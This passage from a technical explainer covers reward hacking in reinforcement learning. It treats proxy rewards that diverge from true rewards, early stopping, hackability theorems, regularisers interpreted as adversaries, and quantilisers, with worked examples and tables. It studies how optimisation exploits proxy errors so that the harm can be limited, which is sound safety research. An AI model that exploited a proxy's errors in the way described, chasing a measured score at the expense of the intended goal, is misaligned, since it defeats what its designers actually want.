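The guarantee holds only if the angle is no larger than the designers' bound. If the designers in the example believed that the angle was at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.65. Training would continue to Z, and true reward would fall to 4. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward where available. In their own experiment they knew both rewards and could calculate the angle, so the test was about as favourable to the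 rule as possible.

Under those conditions, the rule prevented every drop. But it also lost true reward in many cases where continuing would have been harmless. The table shows the losses for training with an entropy bonus. The averages and medians for Boltzmann rationality are within about two percentage points of these.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median true reward lost |
|---|---|---|
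| Random environments | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Gridworlds | 28.8% | 21.1% |
| Gridworlds with a free path to the goal | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| Cliff worlds | 44.5% | 44.4% |

These losses arise because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any reward within the angle $\theta$ could fall, even though most of the others would still rise. In the three-action example with true rewards of 0, 3 and 6, the rule stops at the same point as before, where the policy earns a true reward of 4.67. Further optimisation could have raised it to 6.

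Early stopping improved true reward in some cases, by as much as 62% in one gridworld. For cases where ordinary training caused a drop in true reward, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the size of the drop to the reward lost by stopping early. According to this line, stopping early improves true reward on average only if the drop would have been more than about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. Most drops were much smaller. They conclude that the method is best suited to cases where avoiding a drop matters much more than good performance.

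The rule also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the occupancy measure of each policy, which developers of a large system could only estimate from samples. Even in the small experimental environments, Karwowski and colleagues found exact steepest ascent infeasible, so they approximated it with the two training methods.

### Training for the worst case

Early stopping can only select a policy on the training path. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective that selects from the whole polytope. For each policy, they find the lowest true return under any reward within $\theta$ of the proxy whose projection is as long as the proxy's. Maximising the objective gives the policy whose lowest return is highest.

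Let $v$ be the projection of the policy's occupancy measure, which for a single decision is its displacement from the uniform policy. We can split $v$ into a component $v_\parallel$ in the direction of the proxy and a remainder of length $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. Apart from a constant factor, the worst-case return is then

$$v_\parallel - \tan(\theta)\,v_\perp$$

The proxy determines the value of movement in its own direction. Movement at right angles to it doesn't change the proxy reward but could lower the true reward, so the objective penalises it. The penalty increases with $\theta$ and grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 90°.

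This objective is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave and every local maximum is global. Its maximum doesn't have to be at a corner. In the three-action example with $\theta$ at 22°, the best worst-case policy takes Y with probability 4/9 and Z with probability 5/9. Early stopping ends at the same policy. The policy randomises because the designers don't know whether Y or Z is better.

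Liu and colleagues solve a similar problem, but their set of possible true rewards contains every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy. Their worst-case objective penalises a high chi-squared divergence from that policy. Both methods offer protection only if the true reward lies in the chosen set.

Karwowski and colleagues also sketch an option for designers who can obtain better information, but mostly leave it for future work. Whenever the stopping rule would end training, the designer requests a more accurate proxy, with a tighter bound on its angle to the true reward, and continues training. If repeated requests would eventually shrink the bound to zero, this process reaches the optimal policy for the true reward after a finite number of requests. The designer requests information only when the remaining uncertainty affects which way to change the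 policy.

### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

A stricter standard would require that raising proxy reward never lowers true reward, whatever path training takes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two rewards "hackable" if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and "unhackable" otherwise. Two rewards are unhackable if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return and so never ranks one policy above another.

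They prove that if policies may randomise freely, there are no other cases. The projected angle shows why. Rescale $M\tilde R$ and $MR$ to length 1 and call the results $u$ and $w$. If they differ, moving the occupancy measure in the direction $u-w$ raises proxy reward and lowers true reward. An occupancy measure inside the polytope can move a little in any direction, including this one. The policies before and after the move therefore make the rewards hackable, however small the angle.

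The result still holds if we consider only good policies. It applies to every set of policies that contains a small region with the full dimension of the polytope, such as the set of policies whose proxy return is within a fixed margin of the maximum, or the set of nearly deterministic policies.

Finite sets of policies are different because they may contain no policy in the harmful direction. For any finite set containing at least two policies with different occupancy measures, and for any true reward, Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward without giving them all the same return. The proof gradually rotates the true reward towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. The pair's returns must become equal before their order can reverse, and at that point the rotated reward no longer distinguishes between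 the two policies but doesn't yet contradict the true reward.

The set of deterministic policies is finite, so safe proxies exist for it, but designers can easily miss them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean:

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The proxy never prefers a worse set of rooms |
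| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any single room |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the more valuable kitchen |

Even the proxy in the first row becomes hackable once the robot can randomise. If the robot cleans only the attic with probability 1/2 and otherwise cleans nothing, its expected proxy reward and true reward are both 0.5. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its proxy reward is 0 and its true reward is 1. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

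In the experiment by Karwowski and colleagues, every proxy that ranked policies differently from the true reward was hackable, unless it gave all policies the same value. Yet true reward dropped in fewer than a fifth of all cases. A proxy is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and training may never encounter such a pair. Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward as evidence against the proxy even when training is unlikely to find it. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

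Laidlaw and colleagues reject this standard as too restrictive and define reasonable proxies by correlation instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the standard but applies it to only two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the current version of the proxy. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that the proxy and the true reward are unhackable on this set. The proxy therefore can't rank the optimal policy above the reference policy when the reference policy has higher true reward, but the result doesn't cover the intermediate policies that training produces.

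### Why accuracy on ordinary behaviour is not enough

The angle measures how far two rewards disagree over the whole polytope, but designers usually collect evidence about only a small part of it. Another commenter on the Alignment Forum raised this objection to the work of Karwowski and colleagues, arguing that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation rather than approximation. If a proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value everywhere, maximising it loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value. The familiar failures occur because the proxy is accurate for some behaviour and completely wrong for other behaviour. The commenter's example is a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. The number of dead snakes may have been a fair measure of pest control before the farms existed, but not afterwards.

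The objection casts doubt on whether designers can obtain the bound that the stopping rule needs, though it doesn't affect the proof of the rule. In the five-action example, the correlation between proxy and true reward is slightly positive under the reference policy, yet the projected angle is 160°. The two measures differ because the angle gives the rare action E as much weight as any other. An engineer whose sample missed E might conclude that the angle was close to zero, and would then let training continue all the way to E.

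The same gap separates low error from low regret. Suppose a learned reward has an average absolute error of $\varepsilon$ on the distribution that supplied its training data, and the rarest state-action pair in that distribution has probability $m > 0$. Replacing the true reward with the learned one can change the comparison between two policies by at most the sum of the errors over all pairs. That sum is at most $\varepsilon/m$, because each error counts towards $\varepsilon$ with a weight of at least $m$. So the policy that maximises the learned reward satisfies

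$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

So low error does guarantee low regret if the error is small enough compared with the probability of the rarest pair. In the five-action example, the average error is 0.11, because the proxy is wrong by 110 on an action with probability 0.001. The bound on regret is therefore 110, and the actual regret is 104, the difference between D's true reward of 4 and E's of −100. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the average error would have to be at most 0.001.

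For a language model, the guarantee is useless in practice. If there are $10^{470}$ possible responses to a prompt, the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, so the guarantee would require an error too small to achieve. Testing the learned reward on fresh examples from the same distribution doesn't help either, because optimisation changes the distribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues consider training a policy and measuring its true reward directly, but this takes a lot of resources and makes it hard to tell whether a poor result comes from a bad reward or bad training.

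Regularisation changes the bound by limiting how far the policy can move from the data. Suppose the reference policy supplied the data and the new policy has a density ratio of at most $c$ everywhere. The average error of the learned reward under the new policy is then at most $c\varepsilon$, however rare the rarest pair is. Allowing for the error under the reference policy as well, we get

$$\text{gain in true reward} \ge \text{gain in proxy reward} - (c+1)\,\varepsilon$$

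Always taking D has a density ratio of 10.1 and raises proxy reward by 1.99 compared with the reference policy. The error term is $11.1 \times 0.11 = 1.22$, so the bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.77. The actual gain is 2.10. Always taking E has a density ratio of 1,000 and an error term of 110, so the bound doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward.

A regulariser can also be too weak to help. A penalty of twice the KL divergence leads to the same policy as the idealised training method at $t = 0.5$. This policy takes E 4.6% of the time. Its proxy return is 2.9, up from 2.0 for the reference policy, but its true return is −2.1, down from 1.9.

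## Is randomness itself what makes a policy safer?

A deterministic policy can be safer than a randomised one. In the five-action example, always taking D earns a true reward of 4, while the policy chosen with a penalty of twice the KL divergence randomises over all five actions and earns −2.1 on average. Maximising a proxy also produces a deterministic policy, and that policy can be disastrous. The harm depends on which deterministic policy the maximiser selects and how far it is from the behaviour on which designers checked the proxy.

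### The proxy's error is linear too

The error of a proxy on a state-action pair is $e(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - R(s,a)$, the amount by which it overstates the true reward. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so the difference between two returns is linear as well:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a)$$

The error is both largest and smallest at corners, and the error of a mixture is the weighted average of the errors at its corners. In the five-action example, always taking A, B, C or D has an error of 0, and always taking E has an error of 110, so any policy's error is 110 times its probability of taking E. A policy that chooses uniformly at random has a proxy return of 4, the same as always taking D, but its true return is −18 rather than 4.

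The corner that a maximiser picks is dangerous because proxy reward is true reward plus error, and a search for the highest proxy reward favours corners where the error is large and positive. A designer who picked a corner for some other reason would not have this bias.

Mixing actions can cancel proxy errors of opposite sign without increasing the true reward. In the three-action example, the proxy understates Y's reward by 1 and overstates Z's by 1, so its estimate for an even mixture of the two is exactly right, at 4.5, but always taking Y earns a true reward of 5.

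Randomness can also make a disaster more likely over time. A policy that takes E in 4.6% of its decisions has a 99% chance of taking it at least once in 100 decisions. If taking E once does permanent damage, the average reward per decision understates the danger.

The bound derived earlier from the average error $\varepsilon$ and the largest density ratio $c$ doesn't depend on whether the policy is random, so it also holds for deterministic policies, such as the one that always takes D. But when there are many actions, keeping the density ratio small can require randomness. A policy that always takes action $a$ has a density ratio of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$, so if the reference policy gives every action a small probability, every deterministic policy has a large density ratio. To keep the ratio at or below $c$, a policy has to spread its probability over actions whose combined reference probability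 is at least $1/c$.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) considers the extreme case of this. He splits the true reward into the proxy and an unknown remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages at least $-k$ over human demonstrations. With a continuum of actions, any single action can have zero probability in the demonstrations, so the assumption doesn't limit how bad that action can be. A policy that always takes one action therefore has no guaranteed minimum true reward.

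The policy needs to be random here only because the demonstrations are random. If the reference policy always took A, only a policy that always takes A would have a finite density ratio.

### Remedies that still select a corner

Many attempts to make a maximiser cautious just replace one reward with another. If the new reward is a fixed number for each state-action pair, the objective is still linear and some corner is still optimal.

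Averaging over uncertain rewards is an example. Suppose the designers think E's true reward is −100 with probability $p$ and 10 otherwise. E's average reward is then $10 - 110p$, so the maximiser always takes E if $p$ is below about 5.5% and always takes D if $p$ is above it. This gives the highest expected reward if the probabilities are right. But the policy does not shift gradually from E to D as the danger grows, so it has no margin of safety if the designers underestimate $p$.

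Capping the proxy at 4 has the same flaw as satisficing, because D and E then tie.

Another idea is to subtract a penalty for unusual actions by maximising

$$\tilde R(a) + \lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximiser still takes a single action every time:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Action taken | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.31 | E | −100 |
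| 1.31 to 1.42 | D | 4 |
| 1.42 to 2.47 | C | 3 |
| 2.47 to 3.48 | B | 2 |
| Above 3.48 | A | 1 |

The policy jumps at each boundary, where two actions tie. E and D, for instance, differ by 6 in proxy reward and by 4.6 in log probability, so they tie at $\lambda = 6/4.6 \approx 1.3$.

A KL penalty looks similar, but it contains one more term. If $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, then

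$$\mathbb E_\pi[\tilde R] - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb E_\pi[\tilde R + \lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}] + \lambda H(\pi)$$

The KL penalty is therefore the fixed penalty plus an entropy bonus, and only the bonus is nonlinear. At $\lambda = 2$, the fixed penalty selects C every time and earns 3, while the KL penalty produces the random policy that earns −2.1. The whole loss in this case comes from the randomness, which gives E some probability.

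With many actions, the fixed penalty has the opposite weakness. It still selects one action, and if that action is very rare under the reference policy, the density ratio is enormous. Carey notes that this can cause unlimited losses in algorithms that choose one action to maximise a weighted sum of optimisation and imitation.

### What can make a mixture best

A mixture can be strictly better than every corner if the objective is curved, a constraint rules out the corners, or the designers want to do well in the worst of several cases.

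An objective is strictly concave if a mixture of two different occupancy measures always scores higher than the weighted average of their scores. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives entropy as an example, so adding an entropy bonus to expected reward makes the sum strictly concave. Then two policies can't tie for the maximum, because a mixture of them would score higher than both.

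A strictly concave objective can still have its optimum at a corner. Suppose two actions' rewards differ by $g$, and the designers subtract $\tau/2$ times the sum of the squared action probabilities from the expected reward. The optimal policy takes the better action with probability $\tfrac12 + g/(2\tau)$ when $g$ is less than $\tau$, and always takes it when $g$ is $\tau$ or more. An entropy bonus keeps the optimum away from corners because its slope becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero. Giving an unused action a small enough probability therefore always raises the bonus by more than it lowers expected reward, so the optimal policy gives every action some probability.

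A cap on density ratios leaves the objective linear but removes some corners from the set of permitted policies. If no action may be more than 5 times as probable as under the reference policy, the proxy maximiser takes E with probability 0.005, D with 0.495 and C with 0.5. This is a quantiliser with $q = 1/5$, and its true return is 2.98. Always taking C also respects the cap, and its true return is higher, at 3. So in this example the cap provides the protection, and the randomness comes from maximising the proxy under the cap.

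Worst-case objectives give the clearest reason to randomise. If one of two actions gives a reward of 10 and the other gives 0, and the designers don't know which is which, always taking the same action could yield 0 every time. Choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 5. But each toss still yields 0 half the time, so the guarantee helps little if there is only one decision and a 0 would be ruinous. The guarantee also requires that the rewards not depend on how the coin lands. If an opponent could see the result before choosing the rewards, the guarantee would fall to 0. And if a third action yielded 6 for certain, always taking it would be better than tossing the coin.

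The coin helps because the two actions can't both be bad, so the benefit depends on how their errors are linked. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that if the reward for each state-action pair can be wrong independently of the others, some deterministic policy is optimal, because the worst case lowers all the rewards at once. If the errors in a state share a budget, the optimal policy may be random.

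For example, take two actions with estimated rewards of 2 and 1. If each estimate could be too high by 2, independently of the other, their worst-case rewards are 0 and −1, and the best policy always takes the first action. Suppose instead that the squares of the two errors sum to at most 4. Derman and colleagues prove that the worst case then lowers the expected reward by 2 times the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. The best policy takes the first action 69% of the time, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.18, while always taking it guarantees 0. If the squares could sum to at most 1, the best policy would again always take the first action.

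Zahavy and colleagues change the reward each round, which they interpret as a game against a second player who sets the reward. In the coin example, that player would lower the reward of whichever action had been used more so far, and the average of the policies chosen in response would approach an even mixture. Under their assumptions, the shortfall from the optimum after $K$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt K$.

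Optimising for the worst case can still mean choosing the action with the highest proxy reward. Carey considers true rewards that may exceed the proxy by any amount but fall short of it by at most $c$. The best guarantee then comes either from always taking the action with the highest proxy reward or from copying the demonstrations, never from a policy in between. In the five-action example, copying the reference policy guarantees 1.896, because the proxy overstates its average reward by 0.11. Always taking E guarantees $10 - c$, which is better whenever $c$ is below about 8.1. The actual shortfall is 110, so copying is far better.

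### Regularisers as adversaries

Regularising an objective is mathematically equivalent to preparing for an adversary who alters the reward. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this equivalence is well established in statistical learning theory but less so in reinforcement learning.

The graph of a concave function lies on or below each of its tangents and touches one of them at every point, so the function is the minimum of its tangents. On the policy polytope, each tangent is linear, so it is the return under some reward plus a constant. Maximising a concave objective therefore means maximising the lowest of many returns, each adjusted by its constant. The constants penalise the adversary for changing the reward, and the shape of the regulariser determines the size of each penalty.

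*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves this for any concave objective on occupancy measures, subject to a mild continuity condition. It also proves that the optimal regularised policy is optimal for the fixed reward the adversary chooses. This is consistent with the theorem that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimum. If the regularised policy is random, several deterministic policies are tied for optimal under the adversary's reward, and only the regulariser determines the mixture.

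For a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive exactly what the adversary may do. It subtracts an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the reward of each action, subject to

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda} \le 1$$

A negative $\Delta(a)$ is an increase in reward. To see why this adversary can cost the policy at most the KL penalty, we use the fact that the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average:

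$$\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta] - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\lambda}}{\pi}\right] \le \lambda\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda} \le 0$$

The adversary reaches the limit by choosing $\Delta(a) = \lambda\log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$. This lowers the reward of actions the policy takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of those it takes less often.

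In the five-action example with $\lambda = 2$, the adversary raises A's reward by 1.36 and B's by 0.36, and lowers C's by 0.64, D's by 1.64 and E's by 7.64. Every action then has a reward of 2.36, so the policy cannot gain by changing its probabilities. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that this indifference is typical of equilibria in game theory, and that it holds for every action the optimal policy takes. Over many steps, the adversary obeys the same constraint in each state, and the actions have equal long-run value instead of equal immediate reward. In their gridworld, an agent gets a reward of 5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping in water. In the square beside the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises it for moving towards the water.

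The policy is guaranteed to average at least 2.36 under any reward the adversary is allowed to choose. Its true return is −2.1, so the true reward must lie outside that set. It lies outside for every value of $\lambda$, because the constraint implies that $\Delta$ averages at most 0 under the reference policy. The altered reward must therefore give the reference policy at least the 2.006 that the proxy gives it, and the true reward gives it only 1.896.

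This exclusion depends partly on the overall level of the rewards, which can be shifted by adding a constant to all of them without changing which policy is best. At $\lambda = 2$, raising every true reward by about 96 would bring the true reward into the set. The guarantee for the original true reward is then $2.36 - 96$, or about −94, which is correct but useless. A regulariser therefore always protects against some set of errors, but designers still need a reason to believe that the proxy's actual error is in that set.

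A regulariser doesn't correspond to a unique adversary either. Derman and colleagues match the KL penalty with a smaller set of rewards, in which each action's reward has its own lower limit. If these limits were fixed, the optimum would be deterministic, as explained above, but they change with the policy, so the optimum can be random.

The equivalence can also make planning faster. In a 2021 experiment by Derman and colleagues on a 5-by-5 gridworld with uncertain rewards and transitions, planning took about 119 seconds by solving the worst-case problems directly and 0.03 seconds with the matching regulariser. The errors were independent for each state-action pair, so the method could search only deterministic policies and still be robust.

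### What an entropy bonus protects against

Entropy is a popular regulariser, partly because it keeps an agent exploring during training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that expected reward plus entropy equals the worst-case expected reward over a set of altered reward functions. With an entropy bonus of strength 1, the worst reward function in the set is $R(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$.

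With a finite number of actions, $-\log\pi$ is never negative, so this worst case is at least as good as the original reward for every action. Brekelmans and colleagues object that such a guarantee covers only increases in reward, while designers mainly fear decreases. Eysenbach and Levine themselves say the method is not robust for the reward it was trained on.

Brekelmans and colleagues resolve this by rewriting the entropy bonus as a KL penalty. If $|A|$ is the number of actions, then

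$$H(\pi) = \log|A| - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})$$

The constant $\log|A|$ doesn't affect which policy is optimal, but it does affect the guarantee. Eysenbach and Levine give an example with two actions that have rewards of 2 and 1. The optimal policy takes the first action 73% of the time, whether we treat the bonus as entropy or as a KL penalty. With entropy, the adversary raises both rewards to 2.31. With the KL penalty, it lowers the first reward and raises the second so that both are 1.62, which means only the KL version protects against a decrease.

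An entropy bonus thus corresponds to an adversary that treats all actions alike, because its reference policy is uniform. Under the KL constraint, the adversary can lower an action's reward by less than $\lambda\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$. With a uniform reference over five actions, this limit is $1.6\lambda$ for each action. With the reference policy from the five-action example, it is $0.9\lambda$ for A and $6.9\lambda$ for E. The adversary can then lower the reward of rare actions much more than that of common ones, and designers have seen little evidence that the proxy is right for rare actions.

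The table compares several policies in the five-action example, ordered by true return. Both regularisers have a strength of 2.

| Policy | Entropy | Probability of E | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always C (fixed penalty) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reference policy | 1.29 | 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 1.50 | 4.6% | 2.9 | −2.1 |
| Uniformly random | 1.61 | 20% | 4 | −18 |
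| Entropy bonus | 0.44 | 90% | 9.3 | −90 |
| Always E | 0 | 100% | 10 | −100 |

A stronger entropy bonus reduces the probability of E, but never below 20%, because the policy always gives the highest probability to the action with the highest proxy reward. A stronger KL penalty can bring it as close to 0.1% as the designers like.

Entropy can still help when the environment changes. In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots with and without an entropy bonus, then changed the environment. When they added an obstacle to a pushing task, the deterministic policy nearly always hit it, because it used the same route every time. The random policy had learned several routes, and some of them still worked. In a peg-insertion task, both policies succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly, but only the random one could handle shifts of 1.5 to 2 cm. Across their tests, robustness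 required a fairly large entropy bonus. These experiments don't test whether entropy protects against a reward that is wrong from the start.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested altered rewards in four simulated control tasks. Only the policies trained with entropy did well under the worst-case reward, $R - \log\pi$. But the average of that reward is exactly expected reward plus entropy, which those policies were trained to maximise, so the result is more a confirmation of the mathematics than a measure of protection against realistic errors.

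In their navigation experiment, the benefit of randomness depended on where the policy used it. An agent had to cross a map with penalised regions near the start, and the experimenters later added a new obstacle. The policy trained with entropy acted almost deterministically near the penalised regions and varied its route afterwards, so it often got round the obstacle. Adding the same amount of noise to every action of a deterministic policy could also get the agent round the obstacle, but only by sending it into the penalised regions.

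*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for every set of possible rewards, there is a single reward for which training with an entropy bonus gives an optimal worst-case policy. The proof's reward is $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is such a policy. To write down that reward, designers would first have to solve the worst-case problem, which means deciding which errors in the proxy to guard against.

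## How does choosing at random among the best options limit damage?

The quantiliser relies on the fairly weak assumption that the reference policy's behaviour causes, on average, little harm that the proxy misses. Designers don't have to know which actions cause this harm, because sampling from the best-scoring fraction can't make any action much more likely than it was under the reference policy.

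In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisers, which choose at random among the best options. She was concerned with objectives that leave out things people care about, such as one that rewards an agent for making money on the stock market even if it causes a crash. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, suggests a reference policy that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. A quantiliser using this policy would be a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

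### The algorithm

For a single decision and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1, the quantiliser works as follows:

1. Rank the actions from highest to lowest proxy reward.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the reference probabilities, until the total reaches $q$.
3. Discard everything below that point. If the last action fits only partly, keep the part that fits.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by $q$, so that they sum to 1, and sample an action from them.

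At $q = 1$ the quantiliser copies the reference policy. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that the reference policy sometimes takes.

In the five-action example with $q = 0.3$, the top-ranked actions are E, D and C, whose reference probabilities of 0.001, 0.099 and 0.2 add up to exactly 0.3. Dividing each by 0.3 gives E a probability of 0.33%, D 33% and C 66.7%. The table shows the result for other values of $q$.

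| $q$ | A | B | C | D | E | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 2.01 | 1.90 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 16.5% | 0.17% | 2.68 | 2.49 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 33% | 0.33% | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 4.06 | 2.96 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 2% | 4.12 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 4.60 | −6.40 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 | −100 |

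When choosing at random among the best options, only the order of the proxy rewards matters, not their size. If E's proxy reward were 30 instead of 10, the true returns in the table would stay the same. But under a KL penalty of strength 2, the same change would raise E's probability from 4.6% to 99.9%.

### The guarantee

The hidden cost of an action is the proxy's error from the previous section, $h(a) = \tilde R(a) - R(a)$. Taylor assumes that hidden costs are never negative. Step 4 gives each action at most $1/q$ times its reference probability, so if $Q_q$ is the quantiliser's policy, then

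$$\mathbb E_{Q_q}[h] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,h(a) \le \sum_a \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[h]$$

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the reference policy for $q = 0.1$, and at most 100 times for $q = 0.01$. For example, if the reference policy causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ causes it at most once in 10,000.

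This holds for every non-negative cost function, including one that an adversary designs after seeing the quantiliser's probabilities. The five-action example is a worst case because all of its hidden cost is in E, the action with the highest proxy reward. The quantiliser's expected cost is therefore exactly $1/q$ times the reference policy's 0.11 for every $q$ in the table. If the cost of 110 were instead in an action that the quantiliser discards, its expected cost would be zero.

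### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Suppose the designers know only that hidden costs are never negative and that the reference policy's expected hidden cost is at most $k$. Taylor proved that, under these assumptions, no policy with the same worst-case cost as a quantiliser has a higher proxy return. Carey restates the proof.

The first part finds the worst case for an arbitrary policy $\pi$. Let $L$ be its highest density ratio, and let $a^*$ be the action with that ratio. An adversary can put the entire cost there by setting $h(a^*) = k/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*)$ and every other cost to 0. The reference policy's expected cost is then exactly $k$, as the designers were promised, while the cost of $\pi$ is

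$$\pi(a^*)\,\frac{k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*)} = Lk$$

No cost function can do more damage, for the same reason that a quantiliser's cost is at most $k/q$. If a policy sometimes takes an action the reference policy never takes, its cost has no limit. So a policy can match the quantiliser's worst case of $k/q$ only if none of its density ratios exceeds $1/q$.

The second part finds the highest proxy return under that cap. If a policy takes some action less often than the cap allows, and sometimes takes another action with a lower proxy reward, then shifting probability from the second action to the first raises the proxy return. The policy with the highest proxy return is therefore the quantiliser, which takes the best-scoring actions as often as the cap allows and never takes the rest.

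The guaranteed true return of any policy is its proxy return minus $Lk$, so a quantiliser with some value of $q$ also achieves the highest possible guarantee. In the five-action example, with $k = 0.11$, the best value is $q = 0.3$, which guarantees 2.99. Always taking D guarantees only $4 - 0.11/0.099 = 2.89$. D is the better choice, with a true return of 4, but designers who know only $k$ can't rule out that D is the action with the hidden cost.

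A simpler method is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ actions from the reference policy and takes the one with the highest proxy reward. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most $n$ times its reference probability. Best-of-10 therefore guarantees the same limit on damage as a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$. But it sometimes draws no D or E and picks a worse action, so its proxy return in the example is 3.68 instead of 4.06, and its true return is 2.59 instead of 2.96. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's reference probability and the number of draws, and that letting $n$ grow removes the limit on how far the result can move from the reference policy.

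### A corner of a smaller polytope

As a maximiser under a cap on density ratios, the quantiliser solves the linear program

$$\text{maximise } \sum_a \pi(a)\,\tilde R(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a) = 1,\quad 0 \le \pi(a) \le \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}$$

If an action's reference probability is below $q$, the upper limits cut off its corner of the simplex, so the policy can't always take that action. At $q = 0.3$ in the five-action example, the policy can still always take A or always take B, but it can take C at most 66.7% of the time, D at most 33% and E at most 0.33%.

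At a corner of the smaller polytope, at most one action has a probability strictly between 0 and its limit. If two did, we could shift a little probability from the first to the second, or the same amount from the second to the first. The original policy would be halfway between the two resulting policies, so it would not be a corner. A corner policy therefore gives some actions their maximum probability, at most one other action the remainder, and all other actions zero. The quantiliser is the corner with the highest proxy return.

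So the quantiliser is as extreme as the constraints allow. When $q = 1$, the constraints allow only the reference policy. In the example, every limit is at least 1 when $q = 0.001$, so the polytope is again the full simplex and the quantiliser always chooses E.

### Choosing q

In the example, true return peaks at $q = 0.3$. Lowering $q$ discards the worst-scoring actions that remain and shares their probability among the others. This raises true return if the discarded actions have a lower average true reward than those that stay. Lowering $q$ from $0.6$ to $0.3$ replaces B, which has a true reward of 2, with a mixture of C, D and E that averages 2.99. Lowering $q$ further would replace C, which has a true reward of 3, with a mixture of 99% D and 1% E that averages 2.96.

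Reducing $q$ therefore removes mediocre actions, but if $q$ is too small, most of the actions left do serious hidden harm. When $q$ is below about 0.049, the quantiliser does worse than the reference policy.

Sampling from the best-scoring actions can't fix a proxy on which actions score well only by causing serious hidden harm. True reward then falls as proxy reward rises, so every quantiliser with $q$ below 1 does worse than the reference policy.

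An alternative is to choose among all actions within a fixed margin of the highest proxy reward. This excludes mediocre actions more reliably, but it is more likely to keep only the bad ones. In the example, a margin of 10% leaves only E. The method works better when a safe action can earn the maximum proxy reward. With the proxy capped at 4, D and E tie for the highest reward, and sampling between them in proportion to their reference probabilities gives the same policy as $q = 0.1$.

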